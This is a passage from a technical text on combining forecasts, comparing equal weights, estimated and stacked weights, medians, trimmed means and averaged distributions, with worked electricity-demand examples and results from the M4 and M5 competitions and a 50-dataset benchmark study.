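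Su and colleagues tested the method on 154 Walmart sales series from the M5 forecasting competition, combining the forecasts of the top-ranked teams. They used 21 days of past forecasts to learn the weights and seven days to test them. The scores below are root mean squared scaled errors, which resemble MASE but use squared errors.

| Method | 5 teams | 10 teams | 15 teams | 20 teams | 50 teams |
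|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.348 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.347 | 0.352 | 0.348 | 0.351 | 0.361 |
| Regularised method | 0.340 | 0.337 | 0.335 | 0.339 | 0.345 |
| Single best team | 0.381 | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.390 | 0.387 |
| Stacking | 0.430 | 0.560 | 0.935 | 2.314 | 0.788 |

Stacking did worst with 20 teams, when it had to estimate 20 coefficients from 21 days of data. Its error was more than six times that of the simple average. It used ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero rather than towards equality, and it set no limits on their sign or size. The inverse-variance weights, which ignore correlations, slightly beat equal weights in every column.

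The regularised method's error was 2% to 6% lower than the simple average's, but the test covered only one week. Su and colleagues also tested the method on US survey forecasts from 2000 to 2025. It beat the simple average by 4.1% for GDP growth, 5.7% for changes in unemployment and 2.5% for inflation, averaged over forecasts for the current and next quarter. Methods that used only past errors lost to the simple average in most of these comparisons, perhaps because survey participants come and go.

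Stacking was the best method in one case, forecasting next-quarter changes in unemployment, where its error was 2.521 against 2.713 for the simple average. For the current quarter, its error was 3.372 against 0.814 for the simple average. The test period includes the huge rise in unemployment in spring 2020, so a few quarters may dominate both comparisons.

### A check for a given pool

A forecaster can use the (m − 1)/T formula to judge whether regression weights are worth estimating. The table shows the approximate increase in squared error from estimating the weights.

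| Models (m) | 20 past errors | 50 past errors | 100 past errors | 200 past errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 20% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 11 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

These figures are too low when T is not much larger than m. For normally distributed errors, the increase in loss from estimating the weights is closer to (m − 1)/(T − m), which is 111% instead of 50% for 11 models and 20 past errors. This formula also fits Elliott and Liao's simulations better. With eight forecasts and 100 errors, the loss from estimated weights was about 7.6% above the optimum, compared with the 7% given by the simple formula.

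Only roughly independent errors should count toward T, so when validation windows overlap, the number of non-overlapping windows is a safer value for T. Using one set of weights for many similar series raises T, which is likely one reason learned weights do better in large benchmarks.

The potential gain is harder to know, because the regression makes it look larger than it is. Fitting m − 1 weights lowers the squared error on the data used to fit them by about (m − 1)/T, even if equal weights are optimal. The same weights raise the error on new data by about as much. Estimated weights are therefore likely to help only if they lower the squared error on the past data by more than about 2(m − 1)/T compared with equal weights.

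Suppose the utility has three models and 60 independent past errors for each. On those data, regression weights give a squared error of 14.0 and equal weights give 15.2, which is 8.6% higher. The threshold is 2 × 2/60, or 6.7%, so the regression weights should do about 2% better on new data. With eleven models and 60 errors for each, the threshold would be 33%, and a gap of 8.6% would be a clear reason to keep equal weights.

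## Medians, trimmed means and other robust aggregates

Equal weighting avoids the need to estimate weights, but one badly wrong forecast can pull the average a long way. Robust rules limit that pull. Most of them need no record of past errors, so a forecaster can use them with new models or with a pool whose membership keeps changing.

### Finding the middle of five forecasts

Suppose five models forecast 98, 100, 101, 103 and 180 megawatts. The simple average is 116.4, well above the four forecasts that nearly agree, while the median is 101.

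Let g be the number of forecasts that a trimmed mean drops at each end. A winsorised mean keeps all k values but replaces each of the g lowest with the next one up, and each of the g highest with the next one down. With the forecasts sorted as $\hat y_{(1)}\le\dots\le\hat y_{(k)}$, the formulas are

$$\text{trimmed}=\frac{1}{k-2g}\sum_{i=g+1}^{k-g}\hat y_{(i)},\qquad \text{winsorised}=\frac{1}{k}\left[g\,\hat y_{(g+1)}+\sum_{i=g+1}^{k-g}\hat y_{(i)}+g\,\hat y_{(k-g)}\right]$$

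Both equal the simple average when g is zero and the median when g is as large as possible.

The mode is the value around which the forecasts are densest. *Neural Network Ensemble Operators for Time Series Forecasting* (Kourentzes, Barrow and Crone, 2013) estimates it by placing a small bell curve on each forecast, adding the curves and taking the highest point. The result depends on the width of the curves. In this example, a width of 2 gives a mode of 100.5. A common rule of thumb makes the width proportional to the standard deviation of the forecasts. The outlier inflates the standard deviation, so the rule gives a width of 27 and a mode of 100.8. The difference is small here, but curves that wide could merge two separate clusters. Kourentzes and colleagues therefore use an automatic method that avoids this rule. If several peaks remain, they take the one closest to the previous value.

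A weighted median is robust like an ordinary median, but gives more weight to models that have been more accurate in the past. The forecaster sorts the forecasts, adds up their weights from the lowest forecast upwards, and takes the forecast at which the total reaches half. If the five models, from lowest forecast to highest, have weights of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, the running total is 45% after the third forecast and 70% after the fourth, so the weighted median is the fourth forecast, 103. A weighted average with the same weights would be 124.8.

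| Rule | Calculation | Result | Result if 180 becomes 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 582 / 5 | 116.4 | 180.4 |
| Median | third of five | 101 | 101 |
| Trimmed mean (g = 1) | (100 + 101 + 103) / 3 | 101.3 | 101.3 |
| Winsorised mean (g = 1) | (100 + 100 + 101 + 103 + 103) / 5 | 101.4 | 101.4 |
| Mode (width 2) | highest point of the summed curves | 100.5 | 100.5 |
| Weighted median | weights as above | 103 | 103 |

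### How many bad forecasts a rule tolerates

The breakdown point is the largest share of forecasts that can be arbitrarily wrong without making the combined forecast arbitrarily wrong. It is zero for the mean and g/k for trimmed and winsorised means, which is one in five here. The median tolerates two bad forecasts out of five and five out of eleven, but only one out of three or four. A weighted median tolerates any number of bad forecasts whose combined weight is below one half.

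The median and the trimmed mean respond differently to a second faulty forecast. If the forecast of 103 becomes 190, the median stays at 101, but the trimmed mean rises to 127.

This protection reduces accuracy when none of the forecasts is faulty. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the mean has the lowest error variance. The median's efficiency, defined as the mean's error variance divided by the median's, is 74% for three forecasts and 70% for five, and it approaches 64% as the pool grows. It is somewhat higher for even-sized pools because the median then averages two forecasts. Trimming loses less efficiency than taking the median. With five forecasts and g = 1, the trimmed mean has an efficiency of 88% and the winsorised mean 89%.

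In most pools, the median loses much less efficiency than these figures suggest, because the models share part of their error. The shared part moves the mean and the median equally, so the median loses efficiency only on the rest. The table is based on the assumption that each error is a shared part plus independent normal noise.

| Models | Median's efficiency, independent errors | Extra squared error against the mean, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
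|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 35% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 84% | 19% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 70% | 43% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 66% | 51% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

Even a small share of faulty forecasts can make the median more accurate than the mean. In a large pool with independent errors, if 5% of the forecasts have errors with ten times the usual standard deviation, the median's squared error is only about 29% of the mean's. With faults of that size, the median and the mean are equally accurate when just 0.6% of the forecasts are faulty.

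### How much to trim

In *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, Jose and Winkler (2008) compared trimmed and winsorised means with the simple average on several data sets. Both were slightly more accurate than the simple average and reduced the risk of large errors, and the differences between the two were small. They recommend trimming 10% to 30% of the forecasts or winsorising 15% to 45%, with higher percentages when the forecasts vary more.

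These percentages can have no effect in a small pool. R Documentation's *comb_WA*, the manual page for a winsorised mean in the ForecastComb package, gives the number of forecasts replaced at each end as the pool size times the trim factor, which is 0.9 for nine models and a factor of 10%. If the software rounds down, trimming 10% at each end removes nothing until the pool has ten members, and a forecaster with five models has to trim 20% at each end to remove anything. R's standard trimmed mean applies the percentage to each end, while Excel's TRIMMEAN function splits it between the two ends, so 10% in Excel has no effect on pools smaller than 20.

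Forecasters can also use past data to choose how much to trim. In *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, Taylor and Wang (2025) did this for up to 90 forecasts of the risk of large daily losses on six stock indices, re-estimating the settings every day from the previous 1,800 days. This adds some estimation error, but a simple trimmed mean has only one setting to estimate, whereas a regression on 90 forecasts has about 90 coefficients.

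*Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (2022) uses "trimming" to mean removing whole models from the pool before combining, based on their accuracy, robustness and diversity. A trimmed mean drops individual forecasts instead, so it may drop a model's noon forecast and keep its evening one. The two methods can be used together. For the M4 competition data, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, screened out methods with low accuracy or highly correlated errors and took a trimmed mean of the rest. This combination had a lower risk of a bad forecast than the competition's best combination or the simple average of all nine methods. A trimmed mean of all nine also had a lower risk than either, which suggests that the screening was not essential for reducing risk.

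### Mean against median in practice

Studies disagree about whether the mean or the median is more accurate. Wang and colleagues cite one study that found no significant difference, one by Stock and Watson that favored the mean, and others that recommended the median. Such disagreement would be expected if the answer depends on how often a pool contains a very bad forecast.

This often happens with neural networks. Kourentzes and colleagues trained ensembles of 10 to 100 networks on each of 3,000 monthly US economic series and 443 monthly British retail series. The networks in an ensemble had the same design and differed only in their random starting values or in the resampled data used to train them. Each ensemble forecast up to 12 months ahead from seven origins. The table gives the average MASE for the ensembles trained on resampled data.

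| Data and ensemble size | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| US series, 10 networks | 1.06 | 0.92 | 1.30 |
| US series, 30 networks | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| US series, 100 networks | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Retail series, 10 networks | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| Retail series, 30 networks | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Retail series, 100 networks | 1.27 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

With 100 networks, the median's error was 13% to 14% lower than the mean's. On the retail series, only the median beat a single exponential smoothing model, which scored 1.12. Much of the gain came from a minority of difficult series. The gain was smaller for the typical US series, where the median MASE across series was 0.65 when forecasts were combined by their mean and 0.61 when they were combined by their median.

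The mode needed at least 30 networks, since ten forecasts are too few to estimate a density. Above that size, it was slightly more accurate than the median. The difference was statistically significant, but a gain of about 0.01 in MASE matters little in practice. Robust rules suit these ensembles unusually well because all the networks in an ensemble used the same series, so an outlying forecast was far more likely to result from a training failure than from better information.

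Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020), in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, took the median of forecasts from four models: exponential smoothing, a more flexible variant called complex exponential smoothing, ARIMA and a version of the Theta method. This combination came sixth in the M4 competition. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so it is also a trimmed mean. The mean of the same four forecasts had a 0.3% higher sMAPE over all 100,000 series and the same MASE.

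The mean and median combinations differed substantially only on the 414 hourly series, where the mean's sMAPE was 16.0% higher and its MASE 5.7% higher. Complex exponential smoothing failed on these series, with an sMAPE more than twice that of the median combination. On the monthly series, where no model failed so badly, the mean was 0.3% better on both measures. For this pool, the median protected against one model's failure and lost little accuracy otherwise.

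Petropoulos and Svetunkov also counted how often each model's forecast was one of the middle two. If the four models were interchangeable, each would be there half the time. Complex exponential smoothing contributed to only 27.5% of the yearly forecasts, compared with 59.1% for ordinary exponential smoothing. The median thus gave the models unequal influence without using any past errors. It favoured models that agreed with the others, which were not necessarily the most accurate.

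*Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* also compares the median with weighted averages. The study forecast the final year of 716 weekly series from 27 German and Estonian measurement sites. It combined all 247 possible pools of two or more of its eight models, using the mean, the median, inverse-sMAPE weights and inverse-rank weights for each pool. The most accurate of the 988 ensembles was the median of four models, with an sMAPE of 17.68%. For the same four models, rank weights gave 17.74% and sMAPE weights 17.77%. The best single model had an sMAPE of 18.22%.

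The median beat the weighted averages, even though the researchers computed the weights from errors in the test year, which should have helped the weighted averages. However, the sMAPE weights could not have made much difference, because the four models' errors ranged only from 18.22% to 20.88%. The resulting weights of 23% to 26% are nearly equal. The comparison with the single model is less reliable, because the winning ensemble was the best of 988 in hindsight, while the winning model was the best of only eight. The median was the most common rule among the 100 best ensembles, but the choice of models mattered more than the choice of rule.

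### When the middle is wrong

Suppose demand turns out to be 175 megawatts in the example with five forecasts. The model that forecast 180 was the only one to predict the change, and the median removes its influence. The median is off by 74 megawatts and the mean by 58.6.

The error measure determines how often an outlier has to be right for the mean to be preferable. If demand will be either 101 or 175, the mean has the lower expected squared error when the probability of 175 exceeds about 10%. For absolute error, and so for MASE, it must exceed 50%. A utility that suffers disproportionately from large misses may therefore prefer the mean even if the outlying model is usually wrong.

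Robust rules also depend on most of the forecasts being accurate. The median limits the influence of a minority of forecasts, even when they are the accurate ones. Suppose two models account for a factory closure and forecast demand of 90 and 91, while three do not and forecast 100, 101 and 103. If demand is 90, the median misses by 10 and the mean by 7.

The majority of models in a pool may also be near-copies of one another, in which case the median must lie within their range. If six of eleven models are near-copies that forecast about 130 and the other five are unrelated models that forecast about 100, the median is about 130 and the mean about 116. One remedy is to combine each family of similar models first and then take the median across families, which gives about 100 in this example.

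Large pools often contain families of similar methods. Of Taylor and Wang's 90 methods, 54 were versions of GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility, although they differed in their data and assumptions. Trimmed means were among the best ways to combine the full pool. However, a pool of six methods chosen for diversity gave more accurate forecasts, and performance-based weights worked best for that pool.

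Medians and trimmed means, like weighted averages with non-negative weights, always fall within the range of the forecasts they combine. Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, treats this as a handicap when the forecasters have different information. Suppose demand is normally 100. One model uses a weather forecast and predicts 110 because of a heatwave, while another uses an events calendar and predicts 108 because of a festival. If the effects add up, a forecaster who knew about both would predict 118, but no mean, median or trimmed mean of the two forecasts can exceed 110.

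Another practical drawback of medians is that the median forecasts for the parts may not add up to the median forecast for the total. Suppose three models forecast demand in two regions as 10 and 50, 20 and 20, and 50 and 10. The median is 20 in each region, for a sum of 40, but the median of the three totals is 60. A weighted average avoids this problem if it uses the same weights for each region and for the total.

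### Combining whole distributions

Forecasters can combine probabilistic forecasts by averaging either quantiles or distributions. Quantile averaging takes the mean of the models' values at each probability level. Distribution averaging, also called a linear opinion pool, takes the mean of the probabilities that the models give to each value. If two models issue normal forecasts centred on 100 and 120, each with a standard deviation of 5, an equally weighted quantile average is a normal distribution centred on 110 with the same standard deviation. An equally weighted linear pool also has a mean of 110, but it has peaks near 100 and 120 and a standard deviation of about 11.2.

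| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 5 | 93.6 to 106.4 |
| Model B | 120 | 5 | 113.6 to 126.4 |
| Averaged quantiles | 110 | 5 | 103.6 to 116.4 |
| Averaged distributions | 110 | 11.2 | 95.8 to 124.2 |

The averaged distribution is wider because it includes the models' disagreement. With model means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, its variance is

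$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

Averaging the models' probabilities includes their disagreement in the combined variance. Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics*, note that this variance is therefore generally higher than the individual models' variances. Averaging quantiles leaves the disagreement out. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that both methods give the same mean but averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance.

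A narrower forecast is better only if it remains calibrated, meaning that its 80% intervals contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Suppose two unbiased models each report a standard deviation of 5. The table compares the actual standard deviation of the error in their averaged forecast with the standard deviations that the two methods typically give.

| Models' true error SD | Error correlation | Average's true error SD | Averaged quantiles | Averaged distributions |
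|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.1 | 5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 5 | 5.5 |

When the models are calibrated and independent, averaging their quantiles and averaging their distributions both give intervals that are too wide, but averaging quantiles comes closer to the correct width. When the models are overconfident but independent, averaging distributions widens the intervals to reflect their disagreement, which restores some of the missing uncertainty. When the models are overconfident and make nearly the same errors, both methods give intervals that are far too narrow.

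The empirical results also conflict. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaging quantiles did better on GDP growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whether the averaged distributions were overconfident or underconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies of expert judgment. Averaged quantiles were the most informative, but a statistical test rejected their calibration at the 5% level in 28 studies, compared with two for equally weighted distributions. Experts are often overconfident, and averaging their quantiles leaves the intervals about as narrow. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, found that combining people's intervals can reduce this overconfidence. One of their four methods, enveloping, uses the lowest lower bound and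 the highest upper bound, which would give an interval of 93.6 to 126.4 for the two models above.

Trimming can narrow or widen a pool's intervals. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes exterior trimming, which removes the forecasts with the highest and lowest means, when the intervals are too wide. When the forecasters are overconfident and similar, it recommends interior trimming, which widens the intervals by removing the forecasts in the middle. Unlike a robust rule, interior trimming keeps the outliers.

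When forecasts are combined by taking medians, it makes little difference whether the medians are of quantiles or probabilities. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that taking the median of the cumulative probabilities is equivalent, under certain conditions, to combining quantiles. For example, with an odd number of models and continuous distributions, the median of the 0.9 quantiles is below 120 exactly when most models put the chance of demand below 120 at more than 90%, which also puts the median probability above 90%. Medians of quantiles stay in the right order as long as each model's own quantiles do. The COVID-19 forecast hubs used medians of quantiles to combine many teams' forecasts, and Petropoulos and Svetunkov took medians of the upper and lower interval bounds in M4, where their intervals also ranked sixth.

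## Results across large collections of different series

A different rule worked best for each kind of data discussed so far (surveys, retail sales and grid measurements). A forecaster who needs one default strategy for many kinds of series has to look at results from larger and more varied collections.

### The M4 and M5 competitions

The M4 competition ranked complete forecasting methods on 100,000 series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *The M4 Competition*, report that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical models. The winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, had an sMAPE close to 10% lower than that of the organisers' benchmark combination. The runner-up averaged eight models with weights set by a machine-learning algorithm. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat the benchmark. Simple rules remained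 competitive. The four-model median came sixth, and Wang and colleagues note that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series.

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, describe a contest limited to daily unit sales at Walmart. Teams forecast 28 days ahead for 30,490 product-store pairs, and the organisers added these up into totals for departments, stores, states and the whole company, for 42,840 series in all.

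The winner, an undergraduate named YeonJun Im, trained 220 boosted-tree models and combined them with equal weights. Im grouped the data in three ways: by store (10 groups), by store and product category (30), and by store and department (70). Each group had one recursive model, which used its own forecasts as inputs for later days, and one non-recursive model. Every product in every store belonged to one group of each kind, so its forecast was the average of six models. Im kept both types of model because the recursive ones had been more accurate on average but less stable over the last four 28-day windows of the history.

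The second-placed team averaged five models with equal weights, and the third averaged 43 neural networks. Makridakis and colleagues identify nine combinations among the top 50 teams, only one of which used unequal weights. This is weak evidence against performance weighting, because models built with the same algorithm on overlapping data tend to be about equally accurate, which makes equal weights close to optimal.

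The ranking is also weak evidence of how much averaging contributed. The fourth and fifth teams used a single model for each forecast, yet their error matched that of the 43-network average to three decimals and was only 3% above the winner's. All five teams beat the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing, by more than 20%. Most of that gain must have come from something other than averaging, probably from training each model on many series at once and from using prices, promotions and events. In *Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six earlier contests on the platform that hosted M5 and found that ensembles trained across series tended to beat models fitted to one series at a time. That comparison also doesn't separate the effect of combining models from the effect of sharing data across series.

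M5 also showed how hard it is to select well. Each team had to choose one of its submissions for the final evaluation. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat the exponential smoothing benchmark with the submission they chose, but 672 would have done so with their best one. Makridakis and colleagues blame misleading validation scores for the gap, though part of it is unavoidable because the best submission in hindsight can never do worse than the one chosen in advance.

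### One pool of models, 33 rules

Competition entries differ in their models, data preparation and tuning as well as in how they combine forecasts. Bosch and colleagues isolated the effect of the combination rule by giving every rule the same forecasts from eleven base models. Their 50 datasets cover electricity, traffic, retail sales, weather, disease and the M4 series, at intervals ranging from five-minute to quarterly. They report about 90,000 series in total, but the sizes they list for the individual datasets add up to about 73,000. More than three quarters of those listed series come from M4, but each dataset has the same weight in the averages, so M4 counts as five of the 50 datasets.

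The base models were trained with default settings and scored on five validation windows, and every rule was tested on the final window of each series. Selection chose one model for the whole dataset rather than one for each series. The two multi-layer methods used a predetermined set of 14 stackers and simple rules. One used only the member with the best score on the last validation window, and the other combined all 14 by greedy selection.

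The table gives the best variant of each type, with errors relative to the median forecast. Values below 1 are better than the median, and "best on" counts the datasets on which a method had the lowest error of the eight.

| Method | Variants tested | Relative quantile loss | Best on | Relative MASE | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 (with the mean) | 1.000 | 3 | 1.000 | 7 |
| Single-best selection | 1 | 1.001 | 9 | 1.026 | 8 |
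| Performance weights | 3 | 0.963 | 3 | 0.989 | 2 |
| Greedy selection | 3 | 0.952 | 4 | 0.975 | 4 |
| Linear stacking | 18 | 0.947 | 3 | 0.975 | 3 |
| Nonlinear stacking | 4 | 1.011 | 4 | 1.033 | 5 |
| Selecting one stacker | 1 | 0.973 | 1 | 0.967 | 3 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 1 | 0.945 | 20 | 0.954 | 17 |

The median represents the simple rules because it had a better average rank than the equal-weight mean on both measures. The mean would have been easier to beat, at least by rank.

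Performance weighting reduced the quantile loss by 3.7% but the MASE by only 1.1%. Greedy selection and linear stacking also improved the MASE by only about half as much as the quantile loss. One possible reason is that the quantile loss penalises intervals of the wrong width as well as forecasts with the wrong centre, so weighting can correct more kinds of error.

The best performance weights were also very uneven. Bosch and colleagues scaled the eleven models' losses to sum to one and made each weight proportional to exp(1/s), where s is the model's scaled loss. A model with a loss 20% below average gets about 16 times the weight of an average model, compared with 1.25 times under plain inverse-loss weighting. The rule behaves like an average of the few best models, and it ranked above both milder versions.

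Multi-layer stacking had the lowest average error on both measures, but its error was only 0.2% lower than linear stacking's on quantile loss and about 2% lower on MASE. For the quantile forecasts, it typically added 12 minutes of training, compared with 11 seconds for linear stacking. Combining the stackers was also clearly better on quantile loss than selecting one of them, similar to the result for combining individual forecasting models.

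### Fewer windows and a weaker pool

Bosch and colleagues repeated the comparison with one to five validation windows. Selection did best with only the latest window, which they take as a sign that older data are less informative about the test period. The earlier calculation, in which more windows made a wrong choice less likely, was for a single series with stable errors. Here one window already averages over many series, so adding an older window removes less noise, and the older window is further from the period to be forecast.

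The stackers needed more data, and nonlinear stacking gained the most from extra windows. Multi-layer stacking needs at least two windows, one to train the stackers and one to weight them. With two or more, it performed best and linear stacking came second. When Bosch and colleagues skipped the final step of retraining the stackers on all the windows, training took a third less time and the relative quantile loss rose from 0.945 to 0.950.

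Another test removed the five strongest base models: Chronos-Bolt, two neural networks and both boosted-tree models. That left seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, Theta and three other neural networks.

| Method | Relative quantile loss, all 11 models | Relative quantile loss, weakest 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Single-best selection | 1.001 | 1.058 |
| Performance weights | 0.963 | 0.994 |
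| Greedy selection | 0.952 | 0.990 |
| Linear stacking | 0.947 | 0.978 |
| Nonlinear stacking | 1.011 | 1.002 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 0.947 |

The table shows how much selection depended on having an outstanding model in the pool. Without Chronos-Bolt, the strongest individual model, selection went from tying with the median to doing almost 6% worse, and it was the best method on two datasets instead of nine. Performance weighting lost nearly all of its advantage, since weighting by past accuracy can gain little when no model stands out. Multi-layer stacking kept its lead, perhaps because its stackers can use different weights for different series, steps and quantiles, and so use strengths that an overall score hides. Each column is relative to the median of its own pool, so the table does not show how much accuracy the pool lost overall.

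### Where the ranking reverses

The averages do not show the large differences between datasets. Bosch and colleagues list the quantile loss of each method on each dataset. Of the three basic strategies, performance weighting had the lowest loss on 23 datasets, selection on 15 and the median on 10, while selection and performance weighting tied for lowest on the other two. The advantage of performance weighting was mostly that it was rarely the worst. The median came last on 23 datasets and selection on 22, but performance weighting came last alone on only four.

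The next table shows some of the most extreme results. A value of 1 marks the best of the eight methods on that dataset, and 1.5 means 50% more loss than the best method.

| Dataset | Series | Median | Selection | Performance weights | Linear stacking | Multi-layer stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, hourly | 2,428 | 1.479 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.003 | 1.026 |
| BDG-2 Fox, energy use in buildings | 135 | 1.555 | 1.000 | 1.335 | 1.150 | 1.150 |
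| Influenza-like illness | 375 | 1.072 | 1.077 | 1.000 | 1.027 | 1.048 |
| M4, monthly | 32,436 | 1.043 | 1.436 | 1.097 | 1.078 | 1.000 |
| Australian electricity | 5 | 1.076 | 1.000 | 1.141 | 1.218 | 1.321 |
| GEF17, electricity load | 8 | 1.000 | 2.568 | 1.179 | 1.464 | 1.447 |
| Solar power, 10-minute | 137 | 1.000 | 1.583 | 1.576 | 1.163 | 2.158 |

Selection beat the median on 27 of the 50 datasets, but its average loss was no lower than the median's because some of its errors were very large. On GEF17, the model with the best validation score had more than 2.5 times the loss of the median forecast. Leaving out this dataset, which has only eight series, would lower selection's average loss from 1.001 to about 0.98. The tie between selection and the median therefore depends heavily on two days of electricity demand and is weak evidence for a general rule.

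On the hourly taxi data, by contrast, selection had about a third less loss than the median, which suggests that most models in the pool forecast poorly and so the median was also poor. Performance weighting matched selection here because its weights are so uneven.

Selection was not always safe, even with a large number of series. On the monthly M4 data, which has more than 32,000 series, selection's loss was 38% higher than the median's. Greedy selection had exactly the same loss as selection, so it probably put all its weight on the same model throughout.

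The solar result may partly reflect the times of day that the windows covered. The horizon was 96 ten-minute steps, or 16 hours, so consecutive windows started at different times of day. Of the five validation windows, only the third from the end covered the same hours as the test window. The weights for multi-layer stacking came from the last window, which did not cover the same hours, and a solar model's accuracy around midday is a poor guide to its accuracy overnight. Validation windows lasting a whole number of days would avoid the problem.

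Bosch and colleagues found that multi-layer stacking usually came first or second on the 39 datasets where most methods were within 20% of the best. It tended to do worse on the other 11, where the quality of the stackers varied widely. This is a weakness because the method is meant to remove the need to choose a stacker. They suggest that the top layer needs more validation data than the single window it gets. Dataset sizes support this explanation. The median dataset has about 180 series, and multi-layer stacking was more than 10% behind the best method on seven datasets, all of which have fewer series than that. But it also came first on several small datasets, including two with 14 and 15 series.

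### How firm the averages are

Each dataset has only one test window, which is two days long for most hourly data. All the series in a dataset may share the weather, holidays and faults of those days, so thousands of series do not provide thousands of independent tests. Six of the datasets also come from the same collection of building data, and two are hourly and half-hourly versions of the same taxi series. The comparison therefore rests on somewhat fewer than 50 independent results.

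Bosch and colleagues also used a single random seed. Retraining the neural networks from other starting values would change their forecasts and some of the close rankings, so differences of a few tenths of a percent between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

To represent each type, Bosch and colleagues chose the variant that ranked best on the test data, which favors types with many variants. Selection had only one, while linear stacking had 18. Suppose the 18 were equally good, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points in their average results and a correlation of 0.8 between them. By the earlier formula for the winner's optimism, the top-ranked variant would look about 0.4 points better than it was. That could explain most of linear stacking's 0.5-point lead over greedy selection, but not its lead of more than five points over the median. Linear stacking also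 had a lower loss than the median on 38 datasets and a higher one on only 11. The result for multi-layer stacking does not have this bias, because Bosch and colleagues fixed its components before running the experiments.

### Why weights can win here and lose in surveys

Bosch and colleagues present their results as evidence against the forecast combination puzzle, noting that the early studies behind it used small datasets, statistical models and point forecasts. Their results are easier to reconcile with those studies than this suggests, because the sampling-error explanation of the puzzle already implies that estimated weights should beat equal weights when there are enough past errors and the models differ enough in quality.

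Sharing weights across series provides many more past errors. In a dataset with 180 series and five validation windows, a shared set of weights rests on 900 series-window scores, compared with about 40 errors for each group of forecasters in Elliott and Liao's survey test. The 900 scores are not independent, though. Let ρ be the correlation, between two series in the same window, of the difference in loss between two models. For estimating the average difference, N series are then worth only

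$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

| Series | Correlation ρ | Independent equivalents per window | Over five independent windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | 180 | 900 |
| 180 | 0.01 | 65 | 323 |
| 180 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 48 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 9 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of having 180 series, and no number of series could then provide more information per window than ten independent ones. The last row could describe a few neighbouring regions whose electricity demand depends on the same weather. With so little independent evidence, estimated weights are no more reliable than in a short economic survey, and on GEF17 every learned rule was less accurate than the median.

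The models also differed more than survey forecasters usually do. Equal weights are probably far from optimal for a pool that ranges from seasonal naive to a foundation model. The test with the weaker pool supports this, since most of the gain from performance weighting disappeared without the strongest models.

The successful stackers were also among the simplest. The best linear stacker for point forecasts used eleven weights per dataset, one for each model, and the best for quantile forecasts used eleven for each of the nine quantiles. In both cases the weights had to be positive and sum to one, which avoids the instability of unrestricted regressions. Bosch and colleagues also tested stackers with separate weights for every series, step and quantile. On the monthly M4 data, that means almost 58 million weights, with five past outcomes to estimate each set of eleven. None of these versions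 became the representative of its type.

A contrary result from 2026 also fits this account. Stacking failed badly in the Walmart test by Su and colleagues, where it had unrestricted coefficients and only 21 days of data. Those data came from M5, so stacking can fail even with retail sales and modern models.

Sharing weights across series does not help when the best weights change between the validation windows and the test period. This may have happened in the 90-day store-sales test where the weights learned by Hasson and colleagues did worse than every simple rule. On the store-sales data of Bosch and colleagues, which had 1,782 series, a 16-day horizon and five windows, linear stacking came within 1% of selection, the best method there. The two studies also used different models and methods, but the shorter horizon put the validation data much closer in time to the days being forecast.

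## Choosing the strategy separately for each series

The best linear stackers in the tests by Bosch and colleagues used the same weights for every series in a dataset. Sharing weights across series keeps them stable, but can produce weights that don't suit any individual series.

Suppose the utility forecasts demand in 200 districts. In half of them, ARIMA has an RMSE of 4 megawatts and exponential smoothing has an RMSE of 5. In the other half, these values are reversed. The two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 in every district. Averaged over all the districts, the models have the same score, so shared weights would be one half each. The optimal weight for the better model in each district is 0.71, which would lower the mean squared error from 15.25 to 14.29.

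Separate weights for each district would solve this if the utility could estimate them well. As calculated earlier, they need about 15 independent past errors per district just to match equal weights. With only five, their squared error would be about 17.1, so the utility would do better to ignore the differences between districts.

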